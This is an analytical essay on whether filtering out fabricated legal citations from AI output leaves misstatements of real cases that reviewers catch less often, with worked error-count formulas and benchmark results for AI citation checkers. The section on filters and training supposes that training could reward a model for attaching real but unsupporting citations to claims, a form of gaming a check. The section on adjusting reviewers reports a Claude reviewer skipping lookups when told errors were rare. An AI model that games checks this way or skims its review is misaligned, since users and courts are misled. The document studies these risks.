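# Whether Suppressing Detectable Hallucinations Makes the Remaining AI Errors Harder to Detect

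## Fabricated citations, misstatements and the attempts to remove them

A language model is a program that writes by predicting how a text is likely to continue. A likely continuation can be false, and false or unsupported output of this kind is commonly called hallucination. The best-known hallucination in legal work is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, statute or article that does not exist. A misstatement is a claim about a real source that the source does not support, such as a wrong account of what a court held. Since 2023, AI developers and legal publishers have tried to eliminate fabricated citations, partly by training models differently and partly by checking their output. The effect of this work on misstatements is much less clear. It may leave them unchanged, add to them, or make them easier to overlook.

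### What a legal citation claims

Courts in common-law countries follow earlier decisions, so a lawyer who asserts a rule has to show where it comes from. Here is an invented line from an invented brief about an eviction:

> A landlord who "accepts late rent for six months waives the right to evict for lateness." Harlow v. Brandt, 212 Ex. App. 340, 346 (2009).

The names are those of the parties. The number 212 is the volume of the reporter, the published series that prints a court's opinions (here the made-up "Ex. App."), and 340 is the page where the opinion starts. The next number, 346, is the pinpoint page, or pincite, where a reader should find the quoted words. The year is when the case was decided.

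American lawyers also put short words called signals before a citation to show how the source relates to the sentence. "See" means that the source supports the sentence by inference. When there is no signal, *Legal Writing Manual 4th Edition* explains, the writer is indicating that the authority directly states the proposition or is the source of the quotation. The line about Harlow has no signal, so its author is claiming that the case exists, that it appears at that spot in that volume, that those words are on page 346, and that the court held what the sentence says it held.

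### Five errors, and what a checker needs to find them

Any of those commitments can fail while the line goes on looking normal. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the failures that turn up in real court filings into five types. Applied to the landlord's case, they look like this:

| Error | What the brief contains |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Harlow v. Denning, 912 Ex. App. 77. There is no such case, and the series has no volume 912. |
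| Name and reference that do not match | Harlow v. Brandt, 215 Ex. App. 118. The case at that reference is a quarrel over a fence. |
| Wrong page | Harlow v. Brandt, 212 Ex. App. 340, 351. Page 351 deals with court costs. |
| Altered quotation | "forfeits the right to evict," where the court wrote "waives." |
| Real case cited for something it does not hold | Harlow as authority that accepting a single late payment is enough. |

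A database of case names and reporter numbers is enough to detect the first two errors. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services under a number in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' subscription database, that belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob. An existence check, which confirms that a cited source exists and that its name matches its reference, exposes both errors. The mismatched citation belongs with the fabricated ones because no case has both that name and that number.

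Checking whether a citation exists is cheap and easy to automate. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs such a check on its free database, CourtListener. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file and flags those it cannot find. A flag is only a reason to look further. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the material Liu and colleagues used to test automated checkers.

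Checking for the other three errors requires the opinion itself. Reading it to confirm that it says what the brief claims is a support check, and the work involved varies a lot. To catch a wrong page number, the checker needs a copy with the official page breaks. A word search of the full text can reveal an altered quotation. In one Colorado case, a plaintiff attributed a sentence about courts' power to sanction misconduct to Chambers v. NASCO, a Supreme Court decision about that power. The sentence is not in the opinion, but its subject would not make a reader suspicious.

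A search alone cannot identify the fifth type of error; someone has to work out what the court decided and compare it with what the brief says. In Jakes v. Youngblood, a defamation case, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision for a rule about what a plaintiff must show, but the decision does not address that point. All three of these errors are misstatements, but their harm differs. A wrong page number wastes a reader's time, and a swapped synonym may not change the legal meaning, but the fifth type misstates the law to the judge. Liu and colleagues consider it the type most likely to distort outcomes.

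Others classify these errors in much the same way. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal publisher Lexis plans to label suspect citations in its database as one of four kinds, which are the five above without the wrong page. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* has a longer list, which includes genuine articles or cases that rely on an earlier hallucinated authority. According to the article, the later kinds on its list are harder to catch because they look reliable on the surface while the substance has shifted.

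Some legal errors fall outside the five types. One that Hicks mentions is citing a case that a later court has overturned. Such a case can pass an existence check and a support check, so catching the error requires a citator, a service that tracks what later happened to a decision. Hicks also mentions the needless concession, which only a lawyer who knows the client will notice.

### Mata v. Avianca

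Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca made fabricated citations famous. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, whose firm had limited access to federal cases, asked ChatGPT for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and ChatGPT produced some. The firm relied on them in a filing of March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases.

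In *Mata v. Avianca*, which UNC Law Library calls "patient zero," a law firm cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, demanded copies, the firm sent excerpts that ChatGPT had also generated. On June 22, 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm jointly, and made clear that he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the problem when doubts first arose.

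The lawyer who had done the research testified that he looked for one of the decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, and could not find it. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. His search was a crude but accurate check of whether the case existed, and he explained away the result.

The filing in Mata also misstated real cases, though few people remember this. Avianca's lawyers had complained that the few authorities they could find did not support the points they were cited for. Castel agreed, noting in a footnote that one of the real authorities in the filing supported its point and another did so in part. The fake Varghese opinion had the same defect. Along with nonexistent cases, it cited Begier v. I.R.S., a real Supreme Court decision, with the correct name and reference, on a bankruptcy question that the decision never discusses. A filter that blocked every nonexistent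 case would have prevented most of the scandal but let the misused real cases through.

Castel attached the fake Varghese opinion to his order as an exhibit. Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its text with working links on its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days the publishers had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Checking whether a cited case exists therefore depends on someone keeping the database free of fakes.

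### Filters and training

Suppression takes two forms. The first is a product filter, which acts on a model's output or limits the sources it can use, without changing the model. The simplest filter automatically checks whether each cited work exists and deletes or flags any citation it cannot match.

Legal publishers usually combine such checks with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives both the passages and the question to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of Brown v. Board of Education, a RAG system looks up the case and gives the date,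 whereas a model on its own has only what it retains from training.

RAG makes invented cases less likely because it gives the model real ones to cite. It gives weaker protection against misstatements. Most retrieval systems pick passages by similarity of wording, and a passage can closely resemble the question but come from the wrong state or predate a change in the law. The model can also make mistakes when it summarizes the passages. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its product, but that promise was about the links, and a link can lead to a real opinion that the accompanying sentence misreports. Magesh and colleagues, who counted false claims that a source supports a statement as hallucinations, found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from the commercial tools they tested.

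After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to change the model itself so that it produces answers people rate highly. People compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by predicting how highly people would rate it. The language model then generates many answers, most of which nobody reads, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can be no better than the human judgments behind them, and a rater who has only a few minutes and no access to a law library will judge a citation largely by how it looks.

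Developers can use the same procedure against fabrication by penalizing answers with invented sources or rewarding answers of "I don't know."

A filter that only deletes bad citations cannot add a new misstatement. But a system that generates new answers until the lookup succeeds is selecting them by a test that does not cover the content of the cases. Training could have the same effect more broadly. If a model's score falls when it invents a case, but nobody checks whether the real cases it cites support the text, then attaching a real citation to an unsupported sentence scores as well as stating the law correctly, and may be easier.

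In a Delaware case, opposing counsel pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations in a brief that a law firm had revised with generative AI. The firm filed a corrected version the next day. According to Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the law. The brief still cited a real decision, Perconti v. Thornton Oil, for a principle about fiduciaries' financial interests that the decision does not contain. A word search would have exposed the problem before the edit, but afterwards someone had to read Perconti to find it. The vice chancellor later fined the lawyer $2,500 and did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Because a person made this edit, rather than a filter or training procedure,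 it is not evidence about how models behave, but it shows that a small change can make an easily detected error hard to detect.

### Detectable by whom

Whether an error is detectable depends on who is reviewing, which sources they can open and how much time they have. The lawyer who signed the Mata filing read it for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and noticed nothing wrong. Avianca's lawyers had reason to doubt the filing and the means to check it, and they exposed its errors in two weeks.

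Finding a false or inaccurate citation depends as much on access to the opinion as on diligence. American judicial opinions are in the public domain, but the official federal system charges by the page, and commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 a query, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Free copies often lack the official page numbers. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can therefore find a wrong page reference in a minute, while a litigant working from a free copy may have no way to find it. In Canada, the nonprofit database CanLII offers judgments from all the country's courts for free, but Liu and colleagues note that it does not allow automated access, so people have to check citations there by hand.

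Automated checkers, like human ones, have limited time. Liu and colleagues gave their checkers 30 steps per excerpt, and an excerpt typically contained two case citations. The checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts. The longest brief in their collection has more than 1,000 citations.

### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that suppressing the errors a lookup can find makes the remaining errors harder for reviewers to detect. One possible reason is that a model that would have invented a case might now misdescribe a real one. Reviewers might also have less reason to be suspicious. Anyone who finds an invented case has good reason to distrust the rest of the document, but if every link in a brief works, a busy reviewer may not check anything else.

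The opposing view is that better models and filters leave fewer errors of every kind. A model given the text of the court's opinion is less likely to invent a case and more likely to describe the real one correctly, so both kinds of error should fall together. On this view, the misstatements people now notice were always there, but fabrications used to draw attention away from them.

Liu and colleagues found no steady decline in hallucinated legal citations across eight versions of ChatGPT, up to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They dispute the widespread opinion that legal hallucination is a temporary problem that better models will cure. But they counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so a change in the number of misstatements would not have affected their result.

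## State the claim so that it can be tested

People who say that filters and training make AI errors harder to detect may mean any of three things, and one can be true while the others are false.

In the mildest version of the claim, only the mix of errors changes. Suppression removes errors that reviewers would mostly have caught anyway, so the errors they miss make up a larger share of those that remain. The number of missed errors does not grow, and nobody is worse off.

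Displacement is more serious because suppression then produces new errors that are harder to detect. A model that would have cited the nonexistent Harlow v. Denning now cites Harlow v. Brandt, a real case, for a rule the court never set. The corrected Delaware brief contained this kind of error, although counsel insisted in a letter quoted by Will that its authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced."

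Loss of warning changes how carefully reviewers read. The brief contains the same misstatements as before, but reviewers catch fewer of them because no invented case has made them suspicious.

### Counting what gets through

All three claims concern the number of errors still in a text after someone has reviewed it. For each type of error, multiply the rate at which it occurs by the share that the reviewer misses, then add up the types:

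> undetected errors = sum over types of [errors per 1,000 cited claims × (1 − detection rate)]

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on whether AI assistance saves time, uses the same product for a single type of error. The sum over types matters here because one overall detection rate would hide the differences in detectability that are in dispute. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) makes this point about automated detectors that ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. These detectors are worse at finding wrong answers that the model repeats every time than ones that vary, and an aggregate score hides the difference.

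Each detection rate has to come from a single kind of reviewer because reviewers differ so much in how many errors they catch. In one motion to dismiss, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where the lawyers had misused or misquoted an authority. The opposing lawyers flagged one nonexistent quotation in their response to the same motion.

Errors are counted per 1,000 cited claims because documents differ in how much they cite. Newer models put more citations in each document, according to Liu and colleagues, so the number of errors per brief could rise even as each citation became more reliable.

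### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's drafts contain 60 fabricated citations and 40 misstatements per 1,000 cited claims, and that the reviewer catches 95% of the fabrications but only 30% of the misstatements. The publisher then installs a filter that replaces 58 of the 60 fabrications with sound citations and changes nothing else.

| | Detection rate | Errors before | Undetected before | Errors after | Undetected after |
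|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 95% | 60 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Misstatements | 30% | 40 | 28.0 | 40 | 28.0 |
| Total | | 100 | 31.0 | 42 | 28.1 |

The filter helps somewhat, reducing undetected errors from 31 to 28.1, but the share of errors that go undetected rises from 31% to 67%. Someone who looked only at the filtered drafts would see the 67% and might conclude that the filter had made things worse.

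The filter removed more than half of all errors, but the improvement is small because the reviewer would have found nearly all the fabrications it blocked. Even a small side effect could therefore cancel the improvement.

Start with displacement. Removing a fabrication saves 0.05 of an undetected error, because the reviewer would have missed it one time in twenty. If a misstatement takes its place, that adds 0.70. The filter therefore does net harm once the fraction of removed fabrications that come back as misstatements exceeds

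> (1 − detection rate for fabrications) ÷ (1 − detection rate for misstatements) = 0.05 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 7%

That is just over 4 of the 58. The break-even point depends only on the reviewer's two detection rates, so it would be the same for a filter that blocked half as many fabrications. For a hurried reader who catches 60% of fabrications and 30% of misstatements, it is 57%. For someone who checks nothing, it is 100%, because they miss every error of either type. Careful reviewers have the most to lose from displacement because they were already catching the fabrications.

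Now suppose that no fabrication returns as a misstatement but the reviewer grows less attentive. Undetected errors exceed 31 if the share of misstatements the reviewer catches drops from 30% to below about 23%, which means missing three more of the 40. The two side effects can also cancel the benefit together when neither would alone. If two fabrications return as misstatements and detection falls to 26%, undetected errors total 31.2.

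### Why a rising share proves nothing about displacement

The rows below apply the same hypothetical filter under different assumptions about the misstatements. In each row, the filter leaves 2 fabrications and the reviewer's detection rates stay fixed.

| What happens to misstatements | All errors | Undetected | Share undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 31.0 | 31.0% |
| The model also improves, and they halve | 22 | 14.1 | 64.1% |
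| They stay the same | 42 | 28.1 | 66.9% |
| Ten removed fabrications return as misstatements | 52 | 35.1 | 67.5% |

The share roughly doubles in all three cases, but the number of undetected errors falls by more than half in one and rises by an eighth in another. Anyone using the share to tell these cases apart would need to measure it to within a percentage point or two, and would still be inferring what a count of misstatements shows directly.

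Some shares provide no information about models. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations are false, but they planted most of the errors themselves, in proportions chosen to test checkers evenly. They note that the ratio does not reflect the rate of false citations in documents that models write.

Deleting claims can raise the misstatement rate without adding any misstatements, because it shrinks the denominator. The worked example assumes that a sound citation replaces each blocked one. If a filter instead deletes the 58 claims, 942 remain, and the same 40 misstatements come to 42.5 per 1,000. That is an increase of 2.5, more than half of what it takes to reach the break-even point. Dividing by the number of claims in the unfiltered drafts, or counting errors per question asked, avoids this problem.

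### What an obvious error gives away

The figures so far are based on a fixed 30% detection rate for the reviewer. Loss of warning is the possibility that this rate depends on what else is in the brief.

Suppose that 8 of the 40 misstatements are in briefs that also contain a fabrication. The reviewer notices the fabrication 95% of the time, reads the rest of that brief closely, and catches 90% of its misstatements. Otherwise the rate is still 30%. The chance of catching each of the eight is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 87%, so the reviewer misses about one of them. The reviewer also misses 3 fabrications and 22.4 of the other 32 misstatements, for a total of 26.4 missed errors before filtering.

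If the two surviving fabrications are too few to alert anyone, the number of undetected errors rises to 28.1 after filtering, without any displacement. The only sign of this is a fall in the average detection rate across all 40 misstatements, from 41% before the filter to 30% after it.

This effect has a break-even point too. A misstatement is 57 percentage points less likely to be detected without a fabrication to warn the reader, while the filter prevents 2.9 fabrications that would have gone undetected. The filter therefore does harm if more than about 5 of the 40 misstatements appeared in the same brief as a fabrication. Real briefs can contain both. Cronkite News (2025) describes an Arizona brief in which at least three cited cases did not exist and the court found 12 of 19 to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported." But a brief whose only error is a misstatement is much less likely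 to come to a court's attention or make the news, so sanctions cases probably exaggerate how often the two occur together.

The assumption that matters most is that noticing one error makes people read more closely, and there is experimental evidence on both sides.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Some of the agent's code failed a visible check, and some contained a silent defect that passed it. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. This pattern would be expected if a visible failure put people on guard only briefly. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and over the whole experiment participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen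 a visible failure and about 40% afterward. In interviews before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI had cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it."

Research on visual search suggests the opposite. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality in a scan makes them more likely to miss a second, an effect called satisfaction of search. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 untrained people to find them all. The participants found 58.3% of the hard-to-see faces when these appeared alone and 48.1% when an easy one was also present. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. The untrained participants also stopped searching sooner after finding the easy face, and those who searched longest afterward missed the fewest hard ones.

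Opposing counsel who finds an invented case already has grounds to ask for sanctions and could easily stop checking the rest. If noticing a fabrication lowers the detection rate for the errors around it from 30% to 20%, the hypothetical example starts with 31.8 undetected errors, and the filter's benefit is larger than it first appeared.

The forest result may not carry over, because an invented case in a brief, unlike an easy face in a photograph, is evidence that there are more to find. The same person probably produced the other citations with the same tool and checked them as little. A reviewer who draws that inference will keep reading if there is time. The sign of the effect may therefore depend on the reviewer's job, since someone who has to certify a brief needs to find every error, while someone attacking it needs only one.

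### Reviewers who adjust to a better tool

Loss of warning could also happen gradually, over weeks of using a product that rarely produces anything absurd. In Lijo's model, a reviewer spends more time checking when errors are common and none when they are rare enough, and longer checking makes finding an error more likely. The filter in the worked example cuts total errors from 100 to 42 per 1,000. A reviewer who responds to that total will spend less time checking, even though misstatements are as common as before.

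Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained one wrong figure, and could look up any figure in the companies' filings. When Lijo told it the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. It corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so it had not become worse at recognizing errors. But the prompt set an explicit penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so the experiment is weak evidence of how strongly a busy person would react.

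The nearest evidence on people again comes from visual search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets become rare, searchers become much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings does not reliably change. The shift was larger when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers of legal briefs seldom do. Small studies also tended to report the largest effects. Both findings are reasons to expect a weaker effect in a law office.

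These studies made the target itself rarer. A citation filter makes fabrications rarer, and the question is whether frequent fabrications had kept reviewers alert to misstatements. One result counts against that. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues found that adding common targets to a search did not improve detection of rare ones. Of the seven methods they tried, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also produced more false alarms.

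### What would confirm or refute each claim

If a filter reduces fabrications and does nothing else, the mix of remaining errors will almost certainly change. To confirm this, researchers can count misstatements per 1,000 claims before and after filtering and measure the share of misstatements that reviewers catch. Both numbers should hold steady while fabrications fall. The claim fails if misstatements fall in proportion to fabrications, as the optimistic view of better models predicts, because the share of errors that go undetected would then stay at about 31%.

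Displacement requires misstatements to increase in the answers that would otherwise have contained a fabrication. The total across all answers may not show this increase. If a new model stops making ten of its old misstatements while ten suppressed fabrications return as new ones, the total stays the same even though displacement has occurred. Detecting it requires comparing answers to the same questions with and without the suppression. If the answers that lose a fabrication gain no more misstatements than other answers do, there is no displacement.

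Totals can suggest displacement without showing that it happened. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) sorted invented quantities in financial summaries by how easy they are to detect, from a made-up dollar amount to a vague unsupported claim such as "maintained stable debt levels." They trained one copy of a small model on 1,000 examples of financial writing and another on 3,500. With the larger training set, the share of summaries with made-up amounts fell from 82.5% to 64.6%, while the share with unsupported vague claims rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. Displacement would produce this pattern, but Li and Liu report that the second model often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left it less room to invent amounts. The training was also not meant to suppress anything, and they did not trace whether the new vague claims replaced old dollar figures.

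Following individual errors gives firmer evidence. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports on 346 false statements planted in text that passed through a chain of four AI agents. An AI judge detected 72.0% of them after the first agent and 50.9% after the last. The study involved no filter, but it shows that rewriting alone can make a known error harder to detect, as displacement requires.

To test for loss of warning, researchers would give reviewers briefs with identical misstatements and plant a fabricated citation beside the misstatements in only some of the briefs. The claim holds if reviewers catch fewer misstatements in the briefs without the fabricated citation. It fails if they catch as many or more. Satisfaction of search, in which finding one error makes a reader less likely to find others, would predict that they catch more.

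### Errors that do unequal harm

The formula counts a wrong page number and an invented holding as one error each, despite the difference in harm. Slaw's *Straight Up Made Up* (2025) warns that small changes to a legal test can damage the development of the common law as well as the case at hand. If harm is what matters, each term in the sum needs a weight for it, which changes the break-even points. If an undetected misstatement does twice the harm of an undetected fabrication, the filter becomes a net loss once 3.6% of the blocked fabrications (about 2 of the 58) return.

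A lawyer worried about sanctions might weight them the other way. The other side is likely to find a fabrication that slips past the author, with consequences like those in Mata. If a fabrication counts ten times as much as a misstatement, displacement can reach 71% before the filter stops being worthwhile. The weights therefore depend on whose loss is measured, and published test results should include the unweighted counts for each type so that others can apply their own weights.

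Instead of choosing weights, Lijo reports how long an extra error would have to take to correct for the decision to change. In the loss-of-warning example, the filter lets through about 1.7 more errors per 1,000 claims. If it also saves five hours of review on those claims, it saves time overall as long as each extra error takes less than about three hours to correct. A wrong page number takes far less time than that, but a misread precedent that decides an appeal may take far more.

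## Measure which errors reviewers catch

The reviewer in the worked example caught 95% of fabrications and 30% of misstatements, and those two invented rates determined whether the filter helped or harmed. Researchers have measured real rates for AI checkers, mostly on errors they planted themselves, but there is very little data on lawyers. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely anyone is to catch the failure.

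### Planted errors in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, with 1,300 entries. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 entries are statements of what a case held, which language models wrote for an earlier study. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw and found 42 correct.

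They planted nonexistent citations by combining a made-up reporter with random numbers. To create a mismatch, they swapped in the name or number of another real case. The wrong page numbers they chose still fell inside the right opinion. They replaced a word or two in quotations with synonyms, and they had a language model rewrite holdings so that the meaning changed.

The checker is an agent, a language model that picks one action at a time and gets the result before picking the next. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, open the opinion, search it for a phrase, read selected lines or search the open web. It keeps a list of the citations, quotations and claimed holdings in the excerpt, and after each action it marks every item as correct, hallucinated or pending. With GPT-5 as the model, it averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt.

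The table gives the share of planted errors that four of the six tested systems found. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, has its own way of choosing actions.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Name and reference that do not match | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
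| Real case cited for something it does not hold | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

(Claude Code's 3.6% has a stated margin of 14 points either way, so it may be a misprint.)

All four systems did better on the two errors that a lookup exposes than on misstated holdings. Wrong pages were hard to catch because about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

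The stronger model used a larger share of its actions to read opinions. GPT-5 used 37.3% of its actions to search inside opinions it had already opened, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, used 14.9% that way and nearly half to look up citations. GPT-5 found 84.4% of all planted errors with the agent's tools and 58.2% without them.

These rates can go into the break-even formula for displacement if we treat nonexistent cases as fabrications and misstated holdings as misstatements. The break-even point is zero for GPT-5, about 19% for Claude Code, and about 77% for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 misses no fabrications, so filtering them out doesn't reduce the number of errors it misses, and every fabrication that returns as a misstated holding increases the expected number.

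GPT-5's perfect score probably overstates its ability, however. One of the planted citations, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183," belongs to a series that has never existed. An invented case with a believable number in a real series would be harder to rule out. Fabricated scientific references can also be hard to detect when they closely resemble real ones. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes an automatic checker that passed six fabricated references with titles almost identical to those of real papers. Two also listed the same authors.

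The score for misstated holdings may also be higher than it would be on real briefs. Of the 416 misstated holdings in the benchmark, 258 come from entries that language models wrote, where the checker has only one claim and one citation to check. In a real brief, the claim is harder to find because it is part of a longer argument. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would probably find more.

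### Six false alarms in ten flags

Precision is the share of a checker's flags that point to a real error. Detection rates don't measure this. GPT-5's precision was 40.8%, so about six of every ten flags were false alarms. The F1 score combines precision and recall, the share of errors found, in an average that sits closer to the lower of the two. GPT-5's F1 score was 55.0%. Claude Code found fewer errors than GPT-5 (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were right, so it had the best F1 score in the study, 68.8%.

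A lawyer using such a tool on real work should expect worse precision, because about a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false and most briefs have a smaller share of false citations. If errors were ten times rarer and the agent raised as many false alarms as before, only about 6% of GPT-5's flags would be right. The lawyer might then reasonably start dismissing flags unread, and the 84.4% would no longer describe what the lawyer and the tool catch together.

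Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. Of the 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The better systems searched other sources before deciding. GPT-5 confirmed one missing case by finding a federal court document that quoted the same citation.

Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real errors that people had made. They exposed more than ten mistakes in the original briefs, which Liu and colleagues then added to the answer key. Most were slips such as "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe. One brief from before ChatGPT, in Gametek v. Zynga, misquoted "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad," the same kind of synonym swap that the team had been planting.

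False alarms can also outnumber real errors when the real errors are rare. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a group of AI survey papers were fabricated. A second audit, based on the reference lists in the papers' source files, put the rate at about 0.14%. The first figure came from faults in how the software extracted and classified the citations.

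### Claims that the opinion does not support

A checker given the right court opinion can still accept a false description of it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested seven models for this error with PARCEL, a benchmark of 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Each claim is written like an explanatory parenthetical, the short note that lawyers put after a citation to say why the case matters. For the invented landlord case, the note might be "(holding that six months of accepted late rent waives the right to evict)."

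About a quarter of the claims are accurate and half contradict the decision. The decision neither supports nor contradicts the remaining quarter. Each model received the full decision with one claim and had to label the claim supported, refuted or not found.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, and only one of the seven models fell below 90%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz had also used it to extract the real parentheticals they modeled the claims on.

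The most important mistake for a reviewer to avoid is accepting a claim that the decision does not support, and overall accuracy does not measure this separately. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.5% of such claims, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted 19.2%. On average, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it neither supported nor contradicted. Llama accepted almost half of the second group.

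The difference arises because a reader can reject a claim that contradicts the opinion after finding one sentence that conflicts with it. The reader must read the whole opinion to reject a claim that has no support, because any part of it might support the claim. The Delaware brief, in its use of Perconti, and the defamation brief in Jakes v. Youngblood both contained unsupported claims of this kind.

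Plausible invented citations caused the largest drop. These are claims that the decision discussed a relevant precedent which it never mentions, and on average the models labeled only 72% of them correctly. Fabrications were the easy case in LePhantomCite, but the PARCEL models had no database to search, and the precedent could be real. The error is in the description of the New York decision, so it counts as a misstatement. Catching it takes a support check, because an existence check would pass the claim whenever the precedent was real.

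The size of the drop also depends heavily on Llama, which got 24% of these claims right. The other six models average about 83%. They score roughly the same on another kind of unsupported claim, that the court declined to address an argument when that argument never came up.

Some of the "errors" involve claims that a lawyer would accept. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident." The decision gives only the number of the traffic statute, which does cover that offense. Models that accepted the claim were right about the law, but the benchmark counts this as an error because it allows only what the text itself supports. Demir and Canbaz still consider this a dangerous habit, because a model that relies on its knowledge of the law may miss that the cited case doesn't state the claim. Only eight claims were misjudged by all seven models, so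 running several different checkers could catch much of what one misses.

### What scientists notice in answers about their own work

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists and engineers review AI answers about their own papers. Each expert wrote twelve questions about three of their papers, and a RAG system built on a fairly small open model answered them. The experts first reacted aloud as they read the answers, then reviewed them again with a checklist of possible errors.

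On the first reading, all ten experts found places where the system had misunderstood a paper. Only one noticed made-up citation details, such as a false author, journal or page number, and only because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found them according to the paper's results table, though its text lists fewer.

This is nearly the reverse of the worked example, whose reviewer caught fabrications and missed misstatements. An author knows what the paper says, so they easily notice a misreading but pay no attention to a page number. A lawyer reading about an unfamiliar case lacks that knowledge. The study does not give detection rates, because it counts the experts who noticed at least one error of a type, not the share of errors they caught. The second reading also gave the experts another chance to notice errors, with or without a checklist.

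Peer review suggests that experts often don't check whether citations exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found fabricated references in 275 papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2025, up from 20 the year before, and notes that matching titles against a database is enough to detect them. Reviewers have trouble spotting them because most of the affected papers contain only a few, scattered among real references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in The Lancet that found a similar pattern in biomedicine, with 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per paper.

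None of these counts includes fabrications that reviewers caught before publication, so they cannot give a detection rate either. They show that several specialists can miss an error that a database search would reveal in seconds, if none of them runs the search. If the reviewer in the worked example also skipped the search, they might catch very few fabrications, and a filter that removed fabrications would then do far more good than the 95% figure implied.

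### Lawyers and law students

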